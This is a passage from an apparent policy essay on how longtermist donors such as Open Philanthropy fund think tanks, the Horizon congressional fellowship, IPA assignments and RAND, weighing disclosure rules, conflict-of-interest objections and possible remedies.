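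Cruz had good evidence that GovAI tried to influence American policy. He could also answer the defence that GovAI does academic work, because FARA's exemption for scholars covers only those who do nothing else. His evidence that GovAI acted on anyone's behalf was much weaker. A research collaboration and a shared conference do not show that the British government gave it orders.

Cruz also changed the statute's meaning by shortening it. He quoted it as covering organisations that a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". In the full text, those words describe somebody who gives an agent its instructions. The agent must act at that person's order or request, or under their direction or control, so foreign money alone does not make a think tank a foreign agent.

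No registration or prosecution appears to have followed. Cruz, in the minority, could not compel an answer, and Garland left office two months later. In February 2025 his successor, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a case against a think tank less likely.

Cruz never mentioned GovAI's donors in the letter, and for critics of longtermist funding this omission is the most notable thing about it. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI, but an American foundation is not a foreign principal, and registration would not have forced GovAI to disclose its grants. FARA might in theory apply to Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, if a group lobbied Congress at his request. An ordinary gift from him to a group that already held its views would not be enough.

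Republicans in Congress made similar requests about China in 2026. In June the Office of Senator Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centres, and in July the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a similar request from six House members. Both letters focus on groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. Cotton also complained that two of the four speakers at a Senate panel on AI's "existential threat" were affiliated with the Chinese government. Neither letter names a longtermist donor.

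### Rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Parliament requires an all-party parliamentary group to register any outside source that gives it more than £1,500 in a year, in money or services. A group that takes in more than £12,500 must also publish a statement of its income and spending. A longtermist donor who paid a group directly would therefore appear in the register by name. But if the donor pays a think tank that supplies the group's secretariat, the register may show only the think tank.

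Donors' own records can help fill that gap. The EA Forum's totals for the APPG for Future Generations come from donors' announcements. Reforms that the House of Commons approved in 2023 bar foreign governments, but not private individuals abroad, from paying for an APPG's secretariat.

Among disclosure rules for organisations that advise governments, the European Union's transparency register comes closest to identifying longtermist donors. Organisations must join it before meeting European commissioners or doing certain other kinds of lobbying. Those that do not represent commercial interests must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their annual budget. A think tank with a budget of €2 million would have to name Coefficient Giving for a grant of €300,000, but not for one of €150,000. Because a few donors pay for most work on AI safety and extreme pandemics, many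 specialist groups probably have at least one donor above the threshold. However, organisations fill in their own entries, and the register can show an intermediary instead of the ultimate funder.

### Independent ratings

Outside ratings could help officials quickly judge how open an adviser is. In the 2010s Transparify, a non-profit, gave think tanks up to five stars for how fully they published their donors' names and the amounts given. More recently the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, has scored 50 large American think tanks. Its tracker covers money from foreign governments, the American government and defence contractors, so a grant from Good Ventures would not count towards its totals.

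There appears to be no independent rating of catastrophic-risk think tanks as a group. Without one, nobody can show whether they are more or less secretive than think tanks that work on tax or trade. A single score could also miss gaps in disclosure, since a think tank could earn top marks for naming every donor on its website and still send witnesses to Congress who mention none of them.

### What Open Philanthropy publishes and leaves out

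Defenders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, can fairly point out that it discloses much more than the law requires. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it commits to publishing the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. A grant can take almost two years to become public through a foundation's tax return.

The founders originally wanted to explain every grant in detail. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) announced a retreat from that goal in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. He wrote that two blog posts on the risks of AI had taken more than 70 hours of his own time and still gave only an outline of the reasoning. Staff would now write at length about some grants and publish only the date, amount, recipient and focus area of most others. They would also use the word "transparency" less, because it implied that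 they published nearly everything.

Karnofsky also listed cases in which the funder might have to delay publishing even those basic facts. Publication could reveal its tactics on a contested issue, invite harassment or cause a misunderstanding that would take a long time to correct. He expected such cases to be rare. Open Philanthropy later wrote that some grantees ask for privacy, and that since 2023 it has left the person's name off most pages for grants to individuals. Staff also removed names from some older pages.

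In mid-2025 Open Philanthropy also stopped writing a summary page for most grants. One such page showed that part of a biosecurity grant was for "communications and advocacy capacity" at Johns Hopkins. Readers could not have learned this from a database entry that gave only the recipient, date and amount.

Outsiders cannot tell how much is missing. "Vast majority" presumably refers to the number of grants, so if 2% are unpublished, they could be small scholarships or the largest political grants of the year. The ultimate funder is also harder to identify now that Coefficient advises many donors. When nearly all the money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, readers could assume that a grant on the website was theirs.

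Recipients can also take information down. The FTX Future Fund paid $1.5 million to a global health centre at Stanford University to distribute as small grants for pandemic prevention work. Cheney (2022), citing The Washington Post, reports in *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* that Stanford removed the announcement from its website after FTX collapsed. Stanford understandably wanted to stop advertising a disgraced donor, but it withdrew the information just when the public had most reason to ask who had taken FTX's money. A dated note on the page would have distanced Stanford from FTX just as well.

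### Reasons for secrecy

The case for withholding a name is strongest when publishing it could endanger someone. Open Philanthropy gives the example of grantees in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects. That reason hardly applies to a well-known Washington think tank, whose staff appear in public under their own names.

The US Supreme Court has also protected donors' privacy. In 1958 it ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members had faced threats and lost jobs. In 2021 it struck down a Californian rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The 1958 case protected people with little power against a hostile state government. A billionaire who pays for advice to ministers also has reason to fear retaliation, as Moskovitz has said he does.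 But he has far more influence over public decisions, and the public has a stronger claim to know about it.

Open Philanthropy's worry about its opponents is harder to assess. Some grantees work on contentious political issues, and it believes that disclosing details of their work would help opponents prepare. In a legislature, though, opponents are supposed to have a chance to prepare. Open Philanthropy could reply that companies lobbying against its grantees don't publish their plans either, so disclosing everything would put its own side at a disadvantage. That is a decent argument for a rule that binds everyone, but it does little to justify leaving the decision to each funder, because the grants a funder most wants to keep from opponents are often the ones legislators most need to know about.

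Reputation is the weakest reason for withholding information. An early Open Philanthropy post on the difficulty of openness noted that everything the organisation published could "help or hurt our brand". Karnofsky feared that people would see its work on AI as alarmist. These are real risks to a funder, but any organisation could use them to justify hiding nearly anything awkward.

### Remedies

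The easiest remedy requires no new law. A witness can add a sentence to her written statement naming the largest donors to her institution and to the work she describes, much as scientists disclose their funding at the end of a journal article.

Congress could also make this compulsory by extending the House rule to private money. Joseph Sandler, a Washington lawyer specialising in foreign lobbying, told the Investigative Reporting Workshop that disclosure matters even when funding has not shaped an expert's views, because Congress treats the advice as neutral when it writes laws. He was talking about foreign governments, but the point applies equally to donors who influence which experts Congress hears by choosing whom to fund.

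The European threshold would keep the paperwork manageable. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Johns Hopkins centre averaged $6.7 million a year, which is more than 10% of any annual budget below $67 million, so a witness from the centre would almost certainly have had to name the donor while the grant was running. The same rule would cover witnesses whose institutions depend on funding from AI or drug companies. Congress has shown more interest in foreign money. A House resolution from November 2021, summarised by the bill tracker Legilist, would have tightened disclosure of foreign payments and barred witnesses who knowingly failed to comply. The House never adopted it, and it would not have covered American donors.

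Funders could answer most of the remaining criticism by publishing the number and total value of the grants they keep private each year, broken down by cause. This would not endanger any grantee, and it would show whether these exceptions are as rare as funders say. Outsiders have begun to combine the public records. Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants into one database, where a legislator's aide can search by recipient instead of guessing which donor to check. It does not cover pandemics or nuclear war, and it can include only grants that are already public.

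## Government staff paid by donor-funded programmes

For decades, American foundations and professional societies have paid people to work for a year or two in congressional offices and federal agencies, which are short of specialists and welcome the free help. A congressional aide who checks an adviser's funding may therefore be paid by one of the same donors. Critics object when the donor also wants the government to take up a particular risk.

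### How an outside body pays a government worker

Donor-funded staff usually enter congressional offices through fellowships. An outside programme selects applicants, trains them and introduces them to offices. The fellow and an office choose each other, the programme pays a stipend, and the fellow works full time under the office's senior staff. A fellow who serves in the Senate for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct, and the fellow's supervisor has to tell the Ethics Committee who is paying and how much. Under the House Ethics Manual, offices should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge.

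The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits. A written agreement sets out the person's duties and pay. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The agency can either appoint the person temporarily and pay the salary itself, or leave the person on the home employer's payroll and reimburse all, part or none of the cost. American law normally bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their official work, but the Act makes an exception for the home employer. The borrowed employee must still obey the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances or their employer's.

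| | Who bears the cost | Who directs the work | Whose interests the conflict rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional fellowship | The programme and its donors | The member's or committee's staff | The fellow's and the sponsoring organisation's |
| IPA assignment without reimbursement | The home employer and its donors | The agency | The employee's and the home employer's |
| IPA assignment with full reimbursement | The taxpayer | The agency | The employee's and the home employer's |

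The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) covers executive agencies and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress. Members of Congress rely on House and Senate rules to host fellows in their own offices, although press accounts often treat the IPA as the legal basis for those fellows too.

The table's last column does not show the donor behind the sponsoring organisation. Under the House rule, a foundation could not properly sponsor a fellow to work on a bill that would benefit the foundation. But it can fund a separate non-profit that sponsors fellows and takes no position on any bill.

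### The Horizon fellowship

While recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, Remco Zwetsloot found that engineers who understood AI had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He knew of few programmes that could train them, and Open Philanthropy agreed to try one. Zwetsloot had no charity of his own to receive the money, so the funder housed the project while he ran it, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

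Open Philanthropy publicly announced in 2021 that the programme aimed to grow the community of people who work where American policy meets the funder's "longtermism-motivated work, especially in AI and biosecurity". Its grant page for the first group records $2,869,940 in January 2022 and names all 15 fellows and their hosts. That is about $191,000 per fellow, including the costs of running the programme.

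Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, including Jassi Pannu, who joined the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and later testified to Congress while working there. The other five went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Defense Department, the federal cybersecurity agency and the Department of Health and Human Services. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot chose a fellow who had helped the health department run its programme of free COVID tests and masks, which was ordinary public-health work in an office that had trouble finding staff.

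The programme became an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. It drew little notice until October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, to lead on AI legislation. Each of these three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

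The fellows' involvement in AI law varied. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and was mostly supporting his work on a national commission on biotechnology. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research. The committee had since hired that person. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

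Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, also declined to tell Politico how much the funder had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* have since provided a partial answer, recording $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. That grant was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent body.

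Good Ventures and a fund linked to Open Philanthropy account for about 40% of the $30.1 million. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds and similar accounts, which don't disclose the original donor. The largest payment in 2022, the year Horizon became independent, was $6.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Zwetsloot has said that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon launch grants, and if that payment was Open Philanthropy's money, the 40% share rises to about 61%. Horizon has other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but the filings don't show how much of its funding they provide.

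In a job advertisement in early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training 35 more, its largest group yet. By the summer it was recruiting for 2027 at salaries of $78,000 to $190,000 or more, up from $70,000 to $105,000 in 2022. It listed the White House, the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) and Senate committees among its past hosts.

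### Stretton's conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group POGO, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they should also not draft laws or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page for 2022 applicants lists both "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress among a congressional fellow's tasks.

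Stretton's complaint covers both financial and policy interests. He raised the financial one when he spoke of the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not an AI company, although Moskovitz had invested in one, and Levine called it "misguided" to think that the funder or its grantees were after money. Open Philanthropy openly stated its policy interest, writing on the same programme page that managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology was one of its top priorities. Stretton could therefore still object to the policy interest without the financial claim.

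Zwetsloot first replied that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, Open Philanthropy praised "ideological diversity" and said that candidates did not need any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the passage about shared interests.

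Open Philanthropy's 2022 call for applicants, posted on a forum for effective altruists, is more awkward for Horizon. It listed three things that the selectors would "largely" look for besides seniority: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks", aptitude for policy work, and some relevant expertise. The people chosen would start work in 2023, so the alignment criterion probably applied to many of the fellows in Politico's story.

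An applicant could share one of the funder's priorities without believing that AI will kill everyone. An epidemiologist who thinks talk of AI doom is silly could have qualified through an interest in biosecurity alone. Zwetsloot's denial may therefore be literally true, and the criteria may have changed once Horizon became independent. But the 2022 call is a fairly exact description of donor selection, because the funder paid for people who already cared about its subjects.

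Horizon also says it does not direct fellows to particular offices. Its matching process supports this, because fellows and hosts interview each other and either can refuse. But the programme did help fellows identify "promising" hosts and introduced them to the people hiring. Even without that help, someone trained in AI policy would look for an office that works on AI, and an office writing an AI bill would be keen to have them. A donor who chooses the subject of a fellowship can therefore be fairly confident about what kind of office the fellows will join.

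Supervision is a better defence. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator made his own policy decisions. A fellow has no vote, and a senator can ignore her memo. But offices take these fellows because their permanent staff lack the expertise, so supervisors are less able to notice what a briefing on engineered viruses leaves out. They can check a draft bill line by line more easily than they can judge whether the fellow has raised the right problems.

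Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to similar programmes, of which there are many. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, announced its 16th group, of 15 people, in *Where They're Serving*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run congressional fellowships since the 1970s. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF) Health Policy Fellows programme has placed health professionals in government since 1973, and one of its latest fellows is at the Senate Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare (RWJF Health Policy Fellows, 2026). The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear science and engineering, sends two members to Congress each year, according to its *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* (2026).

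All of these sponsors have opinions about the subjects their fellows know best. If applied evenly, Stretton's rule would keep doctors from working on health and nuclear engineers from working on energy. Horizon is not unusual in this respect, so anyone who objects to it alone needs a further reason, such as the size of one donor's share or the controversy over its views. The older programmes may also have conflicts of interest. In 2023 AAAS placed AI fellows in the Senate with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, all of which had far more direct interests in AI law than Open Philanthropy did. The programmes are not entirely separate either. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on grant records, shows that Horizon gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

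There is little evidence about what the fellows changed. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The bill is in line with what many effective altruists want, but his office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped. Another fellow researched export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is to be expected because the bureau administers them.

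The Examiner also found that Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is decent evidence that the fellows do not all promote the same position, but even fellows who disagree about the answers might bring the same few problems to their offices' attention.

### Skaggs and full disclosure

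David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to fund foreign-policy experts in congressional offices.

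The suspicion of masking does not fit the record well. Open Philanthropy ran the first round under its own name and published every placement, and Horizon publishes its fellows' biographies on its website. Zwetsloot's explanation is that he always planned an independent body with several funders, which is ordinary for a new non-profit.

Skaggs's demand for disclosure is more convincing. A Senate supervisor can comply with the rule by reporting "Horizon" as the source of a fellow's pay, without naming the donor who funded the fellowship. The public learned of the $11.8 million grant only when tax returns became available. Horizon could publish its main donors and their shares of its funding each year, and every host office could link to the list. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it refuses money from donors who want to influence "specific policy outcomes". Full disclosure would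 let outsiders judge how much depends on that promise, which doesn't exclude a donor who wants more biosecurity experts in government but has no particular bill in mind.

### Benjamin Buchanan's White House assignment

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* added a case from the executive branch, based on records it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and used the IPA to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan helped write the administration's AI policy and became one of the main architects of its limits on chip exports to China.

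While Buchanan worked in the White House, Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers, not a donor, therefore paid for his White House work, even though Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of his think tank's money.

More seriously, the Examiner suggested that Buchanan pursued policies supported by Anthropic, an AI company in which Moskovitz had invested. Its main evidence is a 2025 letter in which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. But the first of those controls were by then more than two years old, and many national-security officials with no tie to the company also wanted them. Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied" with the ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President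 Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

It is harder to rule out that the funding affected who was selected. Open Philanthropy's money built the institution where Matheny and Buchanan worked together, and when Matheny needed an expert he recruited a colleague. Buchanan might have held the same views at a university without Open Philanthropy funding, but he would have been less likely to have a future White House official as his boss. The Examiner itself acknowledged this possibility. A ban on outside pay would not have affected his appointment, and without the IPA the White House could have hired him directly.

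### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024, more than four months before his letter about GovAI, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation (NSF). President Biden had ordered federal agencies to take more than 100 actions on AI. The White House said that agencies had finished everything due in the first 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work, and Cruz wanted to know who else had done the work. His letter to the NSF (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) asked it to provide, by 15 July, the name, title, office and duties of everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme, along with copies of their agreements.

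Cruz suspected that outside groups had supplied the missing labour, though his letter also lists more ordinary explanations, such as agencies pausing other projects or giving existing staff more to do. He relied on a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside, wording repeated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*. His two examples of funders were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Both are rich men from the technology industry, but the letter does not show that either was acting for a large AI company.

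He was right about the records, since agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Axios's *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* cites a 2022 Government Accountability Office finding that OPM does not know how often agencies use the programme. The NSF alone had asked for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions without saying which organisations the people came from. Most were probably university scientists on rotation, who have long helped the agency choose research grants, but Congress could not have confirmed that from the budget request.

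The letters appear to have led to no published findings. Axios had predicted a lengthy investigation if Republicans retook the Senate. They did, and in January 2025 Cruz became chairman of the committee, which gave him far more power to demand answers. That month President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and the inquiry seems to have lapsed. When the Examiner published the Buchanan documents the next year, Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

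Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, supports its case by quoting Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Cruz's committee had also hosted a Horizon fellow and then hired that person, though perhaps for the Democratic staff.

Congress could address his complaint about records at little expense by requiring agencies to report each assignment to OPM, including the home employer, the subject of the work and the share of the salary that the government reimburses. The case for this requirement does not depend on his theory about who was secretly exerting influence. Such reporting would have made the Buchanan arrangement public in 2021, along with the fact that taxpayers were paying for it.

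### Recusal, pooled money and public pay

Stretton proposes recusal by subject. Applied broadly, this would end the Horizon fellowship, because fellows join to work on AI and biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy has interests across both. If the rule extended to people whose home institution depends on a donor, it would also have kept Buchanan from working on chip exports. A narrower rule could bar fellows only from bills that their main funder or its grantees are campaigning for, and from matters that affect companies in which the funder has a stake. A biosecurity fellow could then explain to a senator how laboratories make DNA to order, while someone else drafted the bill requiring those laboratories to screen customers. The office would need to keep track of what the funder's grantees were campaigning for, which would be hard for small offices.

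Pooled funding is meant to weaken the link between a donor and a fellow. Several donors pay into one fund, an independent board picks the fellows, and no donor chooses a person or an office. In a blind version, the fellows would not know whose money paid them, so they could not try to please a donor in the hope of a later job or grant. That conflicts with Skaggs's demand that everybody should know who pays the fellows. One compromise would be to publish the donors and their shares without matching any donor to any fellow.

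A pool would also need a cap on each donor's share, or the largest donor would dominate it. Under a 20% cap, Good Ventures' $11.8 million would have required a fund of about $59 million, nearly twice what Horizon received in three years. A pool that pays only for AI and biotechnology would still favour those subjects, however many donors it had. To correct for this selection of subjects, the board would have to be free to fund other specialists, such as flood engineers.

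Zwetsloot himself prefers the third remedy, expertise at public expense. He told Politico that offices should ideally have their own permanent specialists, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped for a day when programmes like his were "no longer necessary". Congress once had its own body of experts, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. One specialist for each of the 535 voting members would cost about $64 million a year, or roughly 1% of the legislative branch's budget, at the $105,000 stipend and $15,000 health allowance that Open Philanthropy offered in 2022.

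House members have been slow to spend money on dedicated AI staff. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found in October that no representative appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first such staffer. Committees have more technical staff, but the majority party hires most of them, and Moran does not sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills.

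Public pay would settle Stretton's objection, because a specialist on a senator's payroll has no outside sponsor whose interests would require her to recuse herself. It would do less to reduce donors' influence over who gets hired. Fellows often move into permanent government jobs, which Founders Pledge counts among Horizon's successes. An office hiring a biosecurity expert would probably find former fellows among its best-qualified applicants, because a donor had paid for their first year in government.

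## Whether think tanks and researchers are independent of their donors

Legislators without specialists on staff get much of their advice from think tanks and university centres, nearly all of which call themselves independent. Critics such as Crozier doubt that they are, but a think tank can be independent in one sense and not in another.

### Three levels of independence

Most think tanks that call themselves independent mean that their researchers decide what the evidence shows and can publish unwelcome results without the donor's permission. A stronger form of independence also lets researchers choose what to study. A third form is the freedom to publicly criticise the donor's priorities or conduct without endangering the next grant.

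A rule that stops donors from editing reports can protect researchers' findings without protecting their choice of topics or their freedom to criticize donors. Suppose a foundation pays an institute to estimate how many people an engineered pandemic could kill. The contract bars the foundation from editing the report, and the researchers publish a much lower figure than it expected. But nobody at the institute has estimated deaths from floods, because no donor offered to pay for that. An economist there thinks the foundation's whole strategy is mistaken, but keeps quiet because the grant is coming up for renewal.

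The topics that think tanks study shape government agendas more than their findings do. A minister who receives six reports on engineered pandemics and none on floods has a fair idea of which problem to attend to before she reads the conclusions, even if all six reports are honest. Donors' control over topics is also harder to check, because there is no record of a study that nobody proposed, whereas a donor who rewrites a conclusion usually leaves evidence such as an email or an angry author.

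No think tank has complete control over its topics, so the useful question is how much room it has to study something its donors did not ask for. The RAND Corporation, one of America's oldest think tanks, did its early work for the Air Force, but its researchers also published on geometry. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, explains that RAND had to allow this freedom to attract very good researchers, though it wanted them to work on practical problems too.

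### Evidence that would separate influence from selection

If a think tank publishes views that its donor holds, the donor may have changed the think tank's views or may have funded it because it already held them. The publication alone cannot show which explanation is right, but comparisons can help.

| Comparison | If the donor selects | If the donor influences |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the first grant | The grantee's views and topics stay the same | They move towards the donor's |
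| After the donor changes priorities | The grantee keeps its topics and looks for other money | Its topics follow the donor's |
| With applicants who narrowly missed a grant | Winners and losers go on saying similar things | They drift apart |
| Between private and public views | The two match | Staff privately disagree with what they publish, or keep silent |

The best comparison for grant winners would be applicants who just missed a grant, because the two groups are alike in most other ways. Researchers could study them only if a funder shared its list of rejected proposals. Even then, a rejected group might change its topic simply because it couldn't afford to continue.

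A donor can also influence an institution by selecting who works there, without changing anyone's mind. If a donor pays a think tank to hire three people who already fear engineered pandemics, their views stay the same, but the think tank publishes far more about pandemics.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

RAND earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, most of it from government work. Matheny became president in 2022, after leaving the Biden White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), he used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security.

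A biosecurity gift, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion, followed in May. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* put it at $10 million. Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which is probably the same gift with a later addition.

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million more in 2024 and later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records a further $2.5 million in May 2025. The six gifts total $41 million, all of it for Matheny to allocate.

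Open Philanthropy gave up a good deal of control by letting Matheny, RAND's president, allocate the money. He spent part of the October gift on RAND's graduate school and on a new centre for China studies, so his discretion seems to have been real. But Open Philanthropy had chosen him carefully. It said it made the first gift partly because it was impressed by his earlier work, including his time at CSET, the Georgetown think tank he had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. It also classed the later AI gifts under its programme on "potential risks from advanced AI". A donor has little need to specify topics when it funds a president who shares its priorities, and if it gives repeatedly, it can stop when it dislikes his choices. Open Philanthropy probably would not have made a sixth gift if Matheny had spent the first five on work unrelated to its priorities.

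### The licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group founded by Pierre Omidyar of eBay. He attached a detailed plan for Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by licensing them. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the email's recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

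RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted privacy because the proposal was not yet final. That would justify keeping a draft among colleagues, but 40 congressional staffers had this one, so it could already shape a bill while opponents of licensing had no chance to answer it.

The dates make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy's gift produced the proposal. The funder made its first gift to RAND that month, and Alstott had probably begun work on such a detailed plan earlier. A better explanation is that the funder chose an institution whose president and senior scientist already shared its concern about advanced AI.

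Hiday also defended RAND more broadly, saying that it has strict guidelines to stop any funder from influencing its "analysis or outcomes" and that the 2023 money had no bearing on its recommendations. This defence concerns findings, and even there it is incomplete, because the guidelines presumably govern RAND's own research and Alstott had presented his plan as something else. Congressional staffers who received the plan from a RAND scientist may not have noticed the difference.

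### RAND's part in the executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In Section 4 he told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write safety standards, and required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The section also covered biosecurity, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

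Accounts of RAND's part in the order differ. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny said RAND had helped to draft it. A spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4. All three accounts could be true if RAND made its recommendations as draft text, but "initial recommendations" understates its role.

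In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who uncovered RAND's role, said that moving from the White House to a think tank that advises it was not necessarily uncommon. He said the bigger issue was the link to an ideological movement with ties to the top AI companies.

Matheny and Alstott knew the officials they were advising, who would probably have listened to them whoever funded RAND. Open Philanthropy's gifts added a research fund and a training programme on the same subjects. It is not clear whether the gifts also paid for the time spent on the drafts.

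Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about its AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. Bordelon understood that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its funding beyond "Here's the area we'd like you to focus on". Funding on those terms could shift RAND's priorities away from subjects that employees had spent years on, even if no one altered a finding.

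Hiday replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic AI risks alongside AI's other effects. RAND has enough staff to do both. But work on those other effects also needs funding, and Bordelon said that the sceptics he spoke to found little money for their work.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about research grants for the new US AI Safety Institute. NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they meant to fund two outside groups, apparently without competition or public notice. They then did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The members also complained that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence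 for their claims.

The letter did not name the two groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified RAND as one of them, citing two unnamed sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. The committee's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny this. But in a footnote, the members gave a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

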